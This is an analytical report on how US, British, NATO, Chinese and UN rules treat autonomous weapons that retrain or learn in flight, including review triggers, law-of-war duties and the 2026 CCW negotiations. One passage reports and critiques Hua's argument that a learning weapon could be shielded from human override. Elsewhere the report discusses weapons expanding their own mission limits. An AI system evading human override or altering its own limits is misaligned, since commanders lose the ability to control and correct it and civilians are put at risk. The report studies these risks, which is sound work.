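Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including semi-autonomous ones and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming drones and missiles. The munition would need both reviews because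 it attacks on its own and nobody supervises it.

The Department of Defense requires another full review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive doesn't define "substantially". Engineers could argue that the retrained classifier uses the same algorithm with different parameters. A reviewer could reply that the netting is a new countermeasure, or that a classifier that changes its answer on 390 of 10,000 images is substantially different.

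The rule does sensibly require officials to compare the new version with the one they approved, rather than with the previous update. The comparison can therefore show when ten small updates have added up to a substantial difference, provided that someone keeps measuring from the approved version.

Online learning is harder to fit into this scheme because the text can be read as treating each update in flight either as a change to the weapon or as a normal function of the approved weapon. Under the first reading, the military has to test every update, which is impossible during a two-hour mission. Under the second, the munition's behaviour could drift a long way without triggering another review.

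The deputy defence secretary can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version explicitly excluded legal review from this waiver. The 2023 version omits that wording, but a separate section, which the waiver does not cover, still requires legal review of modified weapons.

The Pentagon keeps its past decisions private, though they might have clarified what "substantially" means. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, wrote that the revision had not radically changed the policy and called the whole directive an inadequate response to the weapons' dangers.

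### Approving the update process in advance

Before the Pentagon revised the directive, Gregory Allen argued in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the new version had to explain how senior review would treat retrained models. The review was already so demanding that, by 2022, no part of the Pentagon had tried to take a weapon through it. Allen warned that the barrier might become "insurmountable" if every retraining required a new review.

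Suppose the enemy makes an important change every 56 days, and a tested update to the munition takes seven days. If senior review added another 60, each update would arrive 67 days after the change it responded to, and the enemy would already have changed again.

Allen proposed that the officials approve the developers' process for updating software instead of each updated version. The officials would examine how developers collect new training data and test each update, and would list in advance the new features that require another review. He compared this with the rules for cars. Under UN Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer first gets approval for its system for managing software updates. It must go back to the authority if an update affects anything the car's original approval covers.

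For the munition, the officials might approve weekly retraining on new images of the same radar vehicles, as long as each version passes a fixed set of tests. A new type of target, or a move from open country to cities, would need a new approval. The 2023 directive allows this, because the officials can decide how broad their first approval is. But it doesn't mention retraining or require them to set such terms.

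The proposal depends on the quality of the tests. A version that fails on most weather radars could still pass an approved process and be fielded if the test set contains too few of them. The proposal also works only when people can stop a bad version before it flies. An army could approve the procedure by which a munition learns in flight, but it would have to base that approval on tests of the whole course of the munition's learning, which are much harder to run.

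Two newer Pentagon documents address testing. Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A guidebook from February 2025 covers the tests developers run while building them. Both treat testing as continuing throughout a system's life, which suits a model that people retrain often. Continued testing can also detect that a learning system has changed, but if a munition changes in flight, testing may not detect the change until after the attack.

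### An overdue update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September, within 90 days, and then review it every year. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, and the 2023 text seems to remain in force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive never had a fixed revision schedule before. It also argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. That would matter for learning, since the software that changes may be on a server far from the munition.

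The memorandum favours faster adoption of AI but also calls for reliable and controllable systems. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". This is a higher standard than certification for one stated use requires, and a frozen model trained in forests might not meet it in a desert.

Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause was probably aimed at suppliers and hackers, but an enemy who can retrain a munition by placing decoys in its path can also modify it. Read literally, the clause could therefore rule out learning from anything the enemy controls.

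The memorandum leaves responsibility for AI with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Horowitz oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive at the Pentagon.

### What Congress might add

On 8 June 2026 U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), which addresses self-modification more directly than the directive does. The bill would require a weapon to have built-in limits on its actions, targets, area and time, which it "may not expand or modify without explicit human authorization".

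The bill would clearly forbid the munition from widening its search square or adding a third hour to its time limit. Because the bill uses "modify" as well as "expand", the munition might also need permission to shrink its square, for example to avoid a village. The bill's effect on the target classifier is less clear. If the classifier starts to accept weather radars as targets, the munition will attack more kinds of object under the same written order. A court or a reviewer would have to decide whether the limit on targets applies to the wording of the order or to the model's behaviour.

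The bill would also make a new review more likely. It requires one when a changed weapon "materially" differs from the approved one, and drops the condition that the weapon must also fall outside the scope of the earlier approval. Monitoring would have to identify changes that need a new legal review, while the directive's monitoring rule mentions only more tests. The weapon would have to record its target data and decision logic in enough detail for investigators to use after an attack. For a munition that destroys itself and has no radio link, this might be the hardest requirement to meet.

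Under another provision, an uncrewed weapon that loses communications could attack only targets, or types of target, that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2012 directive had a similar rule, but only for semi-autonomous weapons. The munition could probably comply, since its crew selects a type of target before launch, but a drone told to destroy everything it encountered might not.

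The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill two days after Schiff introduced S. 4697. It took most of the draft's text on autonomous weapons from a different bill, by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the 2023 review process into law, set testing criteria, and create a central record of failures and near misses. A record of near misses could be particularly useful for learning systems, because it might reveal a pattern across many units before any one of them noticed it. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the draft would also specify standards for human judgement. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

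A draft from the House Armed Services Committee has one section on deploying AI models rapidly and another on updating the policy for autonomous systems.

### Britain, NATO and China

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), Britain's Ministry of Defence committed to regular reviews and tests of AI systems' performance limits, particularly as the systems learn and evolve or move to new settings, but it set no fixed interval. In November 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that applies across British defence and requires its organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. British policy therefore addresses learning after fielding, but a programme would still have to work out for itself how much change is too much.

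NATO's members agreed on principles for military AI in 2021, with wording that closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles. Under NATO's principles, each application should have well-defined uses and be tested within them throughout its life, and people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A munition that learned a new use in the field would breach the principle on defined uses, but one that learned to do its original job differently might not. The principles don't create a NATO authority to approve weapons, so each country still makes its own decision about an update.

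China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't tell what approval its army would require for a retrained model. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare, in which Chinese defence experts listed poor data, inadequate testing and a lack of trust in AI systems among the obstacles their forces faced. These are the views of individual experts, who may have had reasons to stress weaknesses, such as winning money for research. Still, they are some evidence that China's army would worry about whether learning weapons work before fielding them. China's diplomats have also made proposals about weapons that evolve, but those don't show how the army tests its software.

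### Should weapons be allowed to learn in use?

In 2021 the ethics committee of France's defence ministry recommended that France renounce weapons that could change their own rules for engaging targets beyond a set framework, without commanders assessing the situation. It accepted weapons with some autonomy inside limits that commanders set. The recommendation would still allow some learning in use, such as a drone relearning how to fly with a bent wing.

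Others would allow learning for some functions. S. 4697 takes roughly this approach, because it protects the limits of a mission but doesn't forbid learning inside them. The Defense Science Board went further in 2016, when it encouraged operators to shape systems that kept evolving. The argument for a middle position is that some errors do more harm than others. A munition that learns a bad route may waste fuel, but one that learns to misidentify radars may kill people. However, the two functions interact, since a new route exposes the classifier to new objects.

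Many officials think slow approval is the greater danger. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A November memo also aims to reform the lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

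The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it in initial operation by October 2027. Its mission includes to "operationalize adaptation", according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The phrase seems to mean faster purchasing, since the sentence is about building large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems, though on its own it could also cover weapons that learn. Software may soon change faster too. The Pentagon's procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

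The complaint about delay is reasonable, but Directive 3000.09 is not always the cause. Many counter-drone weapons are exempt from senior review because they defend a base or a ship under an operator's supervision. CSIS quotes an army colonel who worked on such weapons and wrongly believed in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a person to authorise every engagement. In that case, clarifying the directive might have saved more time than weakening it.

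Haste also carries military risks. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked whether the 90-day deadline left enough time to study the risks to American troops, including friendly fire. He warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident, and that allies could respond by restricting American bases or flights.

The argument for speed mostly supports retraining under a process officials have approved in advance. It supports online learning only where people can't get an update to the weapon in time.

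In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue that existing frameworks don't separate weapons that use modern AI from older autonomous ones, even though the AI brings new risks. They propose a definition based on how a weapon behaves, and want AI researchers involved in regulation from drafting the rules to applying them. Under the 2023 directive, a new weapon that follows fixed rules, like Harpy, would go through the same senior review as a munition that rewrites its own classifier. Under the proposed definition, the munition would face extra scrutiny, while the fixed-rule weapon might not.

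This would let officials spend their limited time on the weapons that most need it. It would also rightly cover frozen models, which can fail without changing. But a definition only determines which weapons officials examine more closely. They would still need a numerical threshold, or at least a test, to decide when the munition with the retrained classifier has become a different weapon.

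## What does the law of war require when a weapon changes after its review?

Lawyers who reviewed the munition before the army retrained its classifier face the same problem as defence officials, because they have to decide whether their legal opinion still covers it. They apply the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight and what weapons they may use.

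### Why the rules depend on foresight

Distinction requires an army to direct its attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions in attack requires commanders to do everything feasible to check their targets, spare civilians and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

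With most weapons, a soldier chooses a target and applies these rules to it. The munition's crew can't, because they don't know which vehicle will trigger the dive. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper dated December 2025, the ICRC concludes that before activating the weapon, the crew has to judge every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins at activation, though lawyers disagree about this.

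The rule of distinction therefore requires the crew to know what could trigger a dive. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon without knowing what besides enemy military vehicles might trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. The munition has an advantage here because an air-defence radar is always a military object, whereas a civilian lorry is a lawful target only while it serves a military purpose. The munition loses that advantage if its classifier starts to accept weather radars as targets.

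Proportionality requires the commander to estimate who will be nearby. Suppose the munition hit radars in open fields during trials, where one strike in 50 would have killed a civilian. It then learns that parked radars are easier to hit. The enemy parks them in villages, where one strike in two kills a civilian. The expected harm is now 25 times higher, but the commander still weighs the old figure against the value of a radar.

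The crew must keep taking precautions after launch if it can still call off the attack. Without a radio link it can't, so it must take every precaution beforehand, using what it then knows about the weapon. The ICRC adds that the law may require the army to use another available weapon if that weapon would let people intervene and prevent civilian harm.

### When does a changed weapon become a new one?

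Article 36 requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers judge the weapon's normal or expected use and may attach conditions to their approval. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) points out that the duty also applies in peacetime.

The article binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel are not parties, though the United States has adopted reviews of its own and Israel has not, according to the law journal JUSTICE (2026). Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, reports growing agreement that customary law, which binds all states, requires them at least to ensure they can use their weapons lawfully. But Kwik notes that few states carry out reviews.

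Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) observes that a review normally happens once, whereas suppliers may keep retraining military AI while armies use it. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium exercise in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognised them. The side using those weapons might need to update their software within hours, and the participants asked when such an update would need a new legal review.

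States and lawyers have proposed different triggers for a new review. An ICRC guide's list of weapons to review includes any weapon modified after passing an earlier review. Britain reviews a system again after any change in its "use or capability", according to Kwik, while the Pentagon's test is whether the system differs "substantially". The ICRC's position paper requires a new review if learning affects how a weapon selects or engages targets, and more generally if a modification alters its function or effects.

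| What happens to the munition | Review every change? | Review material changes? | Review changes to targeting? | Review changes in effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers correct a spelling mistake in its maintenance menu | Yes | No | No | No |
| Retraining raises a weather radar's score from 0.84 to 0.93 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| It learns a shorter route that passes more civilian radars | Yes | Disputed | Probably not | Yes |
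| The army moves it, unchanged, from desert to a city | No | Only if the rule covers use | No | Yes |
| Investigators find an old fault in it | No | No | No | No |

Reviewing every change would catch the dangerous updates, but lawyers would also have to review many harmless ones. A rule that requires review only for material changes is more practical, but it does not settle which changes are material in hard cases. A rule that covers only changes to targeting is easier to apply, because engineers know when they have altered the classifier, but it can miss a learned route that takes the weapon near more civilians while the classifier stays the same.

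Changes in a weapon's effects bear most closely on what the law protects, but somebody has to measure those effects before the next attack. For a weapon that people retrain, an army could measure the effects again after any change to the classifier, the tactics or the place of use, and send the lawyers only the versions whose effects had changed.

That doesn't work for online learning, because there is no time for a review between the change and the dive. The original review would have to cover everything the munition could become, since learning is part of its expected use. A reviewer who couldn't foresee that might approve the munition only on condition that its classifier stayed frozen. Kwik thinks the fear that learning instantly invalidates a review is often overstated, because adjusting individual parameters doesn't fundamentally alter an algorithm's behaviour. This is probably true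 of most updates, but the weather radar needs to gain only a little over 0.06 to become a target.

### Does the law already prohibit weapons that learn in use?

Customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that their users can't direct them at a specific military objective or can't limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC argues that a weapon probably falls into this category if learning can change how it works during an attack, so that it uses force in ways its user didn't foresee. It says that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain is like "blind firing". It wants a new treaty to ban such weapons explicitly, and in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) it urges states to keep a related prohibition in a draft UN text.

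If a munition keeps learning, its error rate may have changed since anyone measured it. This differs from the uncertainty armies already accept with artillery. A crew knows only roughly where a shell will land, but it can measure how widely its shells scatter, and the scatter will be much the same tomorrow.

The ICRC's argument is weaker where it says that weapons that "incorporate machine learning" are likely to be unpredictable, because it doesn't distinguish frozen models from those that still learn. Testers can measure a frozen classifier's errors and expect the same errors later under the same conditions.

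Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that a learning weapon might obey the law better if nobody had to approve each attack. It could process more intelligence than a person, and faster, while any explanation it gave a supervisor might be oversimplified or arrive too late. The law requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and Hua reasons that this duty may even require armies to shield the weapon from human intervention if that intervention makes the results worse.

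Hua imagines a weapon that plans to strike a target where ten civilians would die. A supervisor overrides it and picks another target that looks more lawful. In the example as printed, fewer than ten civilians die at the second target, which would mean the supervisor was right, but the argument works only if more than ten die there.

Hua's evidence that machines might judge better is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and found strategies human experts had missed. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the program could lose practice games without hurting anyone. War does not allow this kind of harmless practice, and it often has no clear measure of success.

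Even if Hua is right, approving each attack is different from approving each change to the weapon. A machine might choose targets better than an officer does, but this doesn't show that it still will after learning has changed it. Hua also suggests that human control may matter most during design, testing and verification, and online learning changes the weapon after all three.

### Human override or predictable results?

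Hua discusses two legal scholars who look for a middle way. One, Peter Margulies, proposes "dynamic diligence". Under this standard, a weapon must be able to request human review in riskier settings, such as a city with civilians in it, and people must be able to override its learning at any time. They need not intervene if the weapon does the job as well or better alone. Margulies considers it an empirical question whether human input protects civilians or endangers them.

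A munition without a radio link could neither request help nor receive an override. Even with a link, it would have to detect that it needed help. If it scored a weather radar at 0.93, it might not send a request. Hua objects to the override itself, because people may cancel a good decision that looks strange to them.

Under Alan Schuller's "reasonable predictability" test, a commander may use a learning weapon if it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with the law. Nobody then has to approve each strike, and programming alone can provide the control. Schuller requires predictability only for behaviour that matters legally, so the weapon could take a route nobody foresaw, as long as this didn't make unlawful harm more likely.

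Hua largely accepts this test but wants developers to try the weapon with many different operators, since some will trust it too much and others will interfere too often. Hua would also add a duty of "optimal predictability", which would require the weapon, where feasible, to choose the course most likely to comply with the law. Hua expects the extra programming to cost almost nothing. That seems far too optimistic, because the weapon would need a numerical score for lawfulness, and even "lawful target" has no definition that a computer could apply.

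Schuller's position and the ICRC's are closer than they look. Both would reject a munition whose classifier might learn to attack anything, and both might accept one that learned only about the wind over an empty desert. But the ICRC also requires users to be able to explain how a weapon works, and would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians. Under Schuller's test, strong evidence about the weapon's results could be enough, though for a weapon that learns in use, that evidence would have to cover versions that don't exist yet.

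### Reviewing again after each surprise

Kwik starts from cases where the weapon stays the same but people's knowledge of it changes. In one hypothetical, a drone passes careful tests but misidentifies people in a certain patterned dress when seen from a particular angle. Several platoons use it for a month and kill a number of civilians. Most rules on repeated review wouldn't apply, because nobody has modified the drone.

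Kwik proposes making legal approval provisional. Reviewers would keep collecting data after the weapon enters service and could restrict or withdraw their approval at once. Meanwhile, units would track civilian harm, report it to their superiors and to each other, and respond before the reviewers had finished. A commander who learned of the deaths could ground the drone, use it only where surveillance had found no local civilians, or keep it for defence in places without them. Checking only that nobody nearby wore distinctive clothes would not be enough, because clothing would still be just a guess about the cause.

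Grounding the drones quickly could save many lives. Suppose 100 of them each fly once a day, and the fault kills a civilian on 1% of flights. On average, one civilian would die each day, so grounding the drones after three days instead of 30 would save about 27 lives.

Kwik presents this as best practice rather than existing law, because Article 36 doesn't mention a weapon's use after adoption. The practice would also take staff and surveillance that armies may want elsewhere. Kwik cites Hathaway and Khan, who found that American assessments after attacks were often slow and incomplete.

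Kwik openly accepts that some first accidents will happen, but doesn't excuse avoidable ones, since the proposal applies only on the assumption that the army has already done all the testing and review the law requires. This distinction is hard to enforce in practice, because an army under pressure could test less, call the first deaths unforeseeable and promise to learn from them. States could make this harder by requiring a minimum amount of testing before any provisional approval and by confining early missions to places without civilians.

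Online learning weakens the proposal further. The army can learn about all its drones from one accident if they are identical, but if each has learned separately, each may have an accident that the others' accidents gave no warning of. Kwik suggests that systems record their inputs and outputs, as an airliner's black box does, but the munition would destroy its recording along with itself.

### What must the commander have known?

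A commander who fails to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent subordinates' war crimes can be guilty of those crimes, as Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) explains. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces this principle, called command responsibility, to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, it applies if a military commander knew or should have known of the crimes.

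Command responsibility fits a munition badly. According to the website Rethinking SLIC, the doctrine presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine can't form the necessary intent. A prosecutor would more naturally treat the commander as the person who launched the attack, and would then have to prove what the commander knew. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* warns that unpredictable adaptation makes both intent and negligence very hard to prove.

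Suppose engineers tell a commander that the munition reliably ignores weather radars, then field a retrained version without telling the commander. A few days later, the new version fails to ignore one and kills the staff of a weather station. The commander would probably not be guilty. In Kwik's view, a risk that the decision-maker didn't know about can't establish a guilty mind, even if it could have been discovered. Suspicion would shift to whoever released the update, but that person may not have known about the fault either.

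The commander's position is worse if the briefing included a warning that the munition keeps learning, because the commander then knew that Monday's information might be out of date by Thursday. Launching without a new check might not be a war crime, since many war crimes require intent or knowledge rather than carelessness alone. But under the ICRC's reading, the attack would be unlawful if the commander could no longer sufficiently predict the weapon's effects. The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty.

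If a munition has no antenna, like the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, the commander can do nothing if it changes after launch, so a court could judge only the decision to launch it. Earlier accidents would count heavily in that judgement, since Kwik argues that continuing to use a system despite clear warnings is unreasonable.

*Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) calls for a rethink of the legal framework, partly so that responsibility doesn't fall on the wrong people. Some of that rethink could start with weapons reviews, which Buchan thinks should help commanders understand how they can use AI lawfully. An army could give the commander a short statement with every new version, listing what has changed, where testers have tried it and which civilian objects it still confuses with targets. Nobody could write that statement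 before the attack if the munition rewrites its classifier in flight.

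## What limits on self-modification have states discussed at the United Nations?

Each army currently decides how far a weapon may change before it needs another review. Governments have discussed common limits in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which regulates or bans weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings on autonomous weapons. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) later replaced these meetings. From 2024 to 2026 its task was to draft elements of an "instrument", a word that leaves open whether the result will be a treaty.

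### China's "evolution" criterion

In an April 2018 working paper for the group, China named learning as one of five basic characteristics of the weapons it wanted the talks to cover. In 2022 it used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

| Characteristic | Meaning in China's papers | Does a munition that learns in flight have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough to kill | Yes |
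| Autonomy | No person intervenes during the whole task | Yes, once it is launched |
| No termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes if it has no radio link, though it destroys itself when its time is up |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills whatever the conditions, setting or target | No, because it looks for one type of vehicle |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected | Possibly |

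On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. The munition would therefore fall outside the definition even if it rewrote its classifier every minute. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five. The law of war already prohibits a weapon that kills regardless of its target, so the learning criterion in this definition forbids nothing that was lawful before.

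"Evolution" is also hard to establish because it depends on what people expected. If a manufacturer announced that its munition might learn to attack any vehicle with a transmitter, that behaviour would no longer exceed expectations, but it would be just as dangerous. China's 2022 paper also describes an acceptable category, for highly autonomous weapons that stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time. A munition without a radio link fits neither the acceptable category nor the unacceptable one.

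Critics think the narrow definition let China support a ban without giving up much. In April 2018 its delegation backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Elsa Kania, an American researcher who studies China's military, called this approach "strategic ambiguity". A more generous reading is that China had identified a real danger, since a weapon that learns can act in ways its users did not foresee.

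### A clause on mission parameters

The chair of the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft text between rounds of talks. Under the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". The clause explicitly covers changes through "real-time machine learning", or online learning. It doesn't define mission parameters, but the previous clause lists limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks.

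In January 2026 the Chair discussed this version online with observers, including campaign groups and states outside the convention. According to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026), the word "significantly" worried some of them. One obvious problem is that the clause doesn't specify a starting point for measuring a change. Suppose the munition lengthens each side of its search square by 1% a minute. No single step looks significant, but in two hours each side would grow from 20 kilometres to 66.

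By the group's last session, which began on 31 August, the wording had changed from "significantly" to "substantially". It now allowed a substantial change to the system only if a person carried it out or authorised it. Several delegations objected on 1 September, according to unofficial speech-recognition transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

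Israel wanted to drop the requirement for human approval of changes and forbid only those that would violate the law of war. It argued that a system might lawfully update itself within limits people had set in advance. Israel's wording, however, would also allow a munition to expand its assigned area over empty desert against its crew's orders, as long as it harmed nobody unlawfully.

Belgium thought the clause was too weak because anyone could approve a change, even an employee of the manufacturer. It wanted the approval to come from "a human operating the system".

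China feared that the clause would require constant human control and rule out reliable authorisation in advance. It had called evolving weapons unacceptable four years earlier, but it was now resisting a limit on much milder forms of self-modification. The United States called the clause problematic for practical and legal reasons.

On 3 September the Chair changed the threshold again, to "material". He said words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to that day's United Nations transcript. Britain had proposed "material" for a different clause, arguing that the term is more familiar in weapons reviews.

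Lawyers usually call a change material if it could have altered a decision. On that reading, the size of a change matters less than its consequences. Moving the edge of the square two kilometres into empty desert might not be material, while moving it 200 metres into a village would be. This standard is closer to what the law protects than "significantly" was. But the munition would have to detect what was in the extra strip of land to determine whether the change required permission.

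On 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood that the clause would not rule out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including navigation and self-protection. No other state has to accept this reading, and Türkiye gave it before the closed session in which the group finished the text. The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, that night. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Chair confirmed that the report includes measures for exercising control and human judgment, but he did not go through their wording.

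### What the clause would leave open

The version of the clause that delegates debated in September would stop the munition from adding a third hour to its mission or making a second attack unless a person approved. If the munition had no radio link, nobody could give approval, so it would have to keep its original limits. An army could comply by using a runtime monitor that learning can't alter.

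Within those limits, the munition could learn to change almost anything, including its route, its height and how long it waits before a dive. It could probably also change what it recognises as a target, because the clause, like Schiff's Senate bill, doesn't specify whether a limit on targets applies to the wording of the order or to the classifier's behaviour.

The clause also does not address orders that were too broad from the start. The ten drones reportedly sent towards Bakhmut were told to destroy everything they encountered, so there was no limit on their targets that could be modified. The neighbouring clause on restricting targets, time and area is meant to prevent such orders, but there was also disagreement over whether it should be mandatory. The ICRC argued that none of these measures should be optional. Israel called them practical tools for particular circumstances, and Finland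 accepted the list as examples.

The September draft dropped the number of attacks from that neighbouring clause. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the explicit limit back, although Norway accepted that "scale of operation" covered it. The omission wouldn't affect a munition with one warhead, but if a reusable drone raised its own limit from two attacks to six, its owner might argue that the number had never been a mission parameter.

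It can also be unclear which machines make up "the system". The final report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, this combination may change with the circumstances, and it may not be possible to determine it in advance. For example, if a munition starts to receive target reports from a new drone halfway through its flight, it may attack different vehicles even though its mission parameters and its own software have not changed.

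### When a modification needs a new review

A second clause in the December text covers changes in target recognition. Under it, states should review any modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects, to ensure compliance with the law of war.

| Change to the munition | Clause on mission parameters | Clause on reviewing modifications |
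|---|---|---|
| It adds a third hour to its time limit | Needs a person's approval | Needs a review if the expected effects change enough |
| It learns a shorter route inside its square | Allowed | Needs a review if the route passes many more civilian radars |
| A weather radar's score rises from 0.84 to 0.93 | Probably allowed | Needs a review |
| Engineers retrain its classifier between missions | Does not apply, because people made the change | Needs a review if recognition changes enough |

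The review clause works best for retraining. For online learning, it has the same gap as the Pentagon's directive, because the December wording leaves unclear whether an update made in flight counts as a modification or as a normal function of the approved weapon.

Pakistan told the group on 2 September that reviewing modifications mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. The United Nations transcript for that morning also records two attempts to remove the clause on such reviews. Russia considered the clause unnecessary because it thought the ordinary duty to review weapons already covered modifications.

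The United States proposed deleting the clause or narrowing it. Under its narrower wording, a modification should lead to a review if it could make every use of the weapon unlawful, or could substantially change the circumstances in which the weapon may lawfully be used. This test focuses on whether the weapon can be used lawfully. It could still require a review in the weather radar example, since an army might have to keep the changed munition away from places that have such a radar. But officials would need a fair idea of what a review would find before they could decide whether to hold one.

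That afternoon, Ukraine responded to the argument that the clause duplicates existing duties by saying that one part of the paragraph concerns new weapons and the other concerns changes to existing weapons. In the same United Nations transcript, Britain proposed replacing the test of "substantial" impact with "material" impact, and Mozambique also favoured "material". The next day, the Chair adopted "material" throughout the draft.

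### The dispute over "predictable" and "reliable"

Neither word appears in the December text. Some observers at the January meeting asked for them back, and the draft final report of 7 July (listed by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, 2026) restored them in a paragraph on making sure that people understand a weapon's abilities and limits. In August the Chair suggested removing the qualifier "adequately" and extending the requirement to cover a weapon's effects as well as how it operates.

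That would have set a standard so demanding that even Harpy could not fully meet it, because its crew doesn't know which radar it will hit. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability "is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems" and asked for the qualifier to be restored.

Australia and Britain wanted a similar compromise. Australia argued that a weapon has to be predictable enough to inform human judgment and keep its effects lawful. Britain proposed the wording "sufficiently predictable" and wanted the text to refer to "anticipated" effects. It also suggested dropping a separate requirement that weapons be "traceable", because it thought "explainable" would cover this. Engineers usually call a system traceable if they can reconstruct the data and logic behind an output.

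Ukraine, which was fighting a war with such technology, supported keeping both words. Its delegate argued that anyone responsible for using a weapon must want it to be reliable and predictable, so the requirement was "ordinary common sense". Ukraine's support suggests that a country at war need not see the requirement as a burden, although an army might accept an unreliable weapon if it had nothing better.

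Pakistan explained most clearly what references to predictability and reliability would add. A commander has to judge an attack by its expected effects, which is possible only if the weapon is predictable, meaning that its behaviour can be foreseen. That judgment is useful only if the weapon is also reliable, meaning that it consistently behaves as foreseen.

With the qualifier, a munition with a frozen or retrained classifier could meet such a requirement if it had good test results. A munition that kept changing its classifier in flight would have great difficulty meeting it, so the requirement could have covered the learning that the clause on mission parameters probably allows.

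Russia and the United States stated their objections publicly on 2 September. Russia said it still did not understand exactly what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them. It offered to help define the terms but would not accept them undefined. This was a fair complaint, since UNIDIR had found "predictability" ambiguous.

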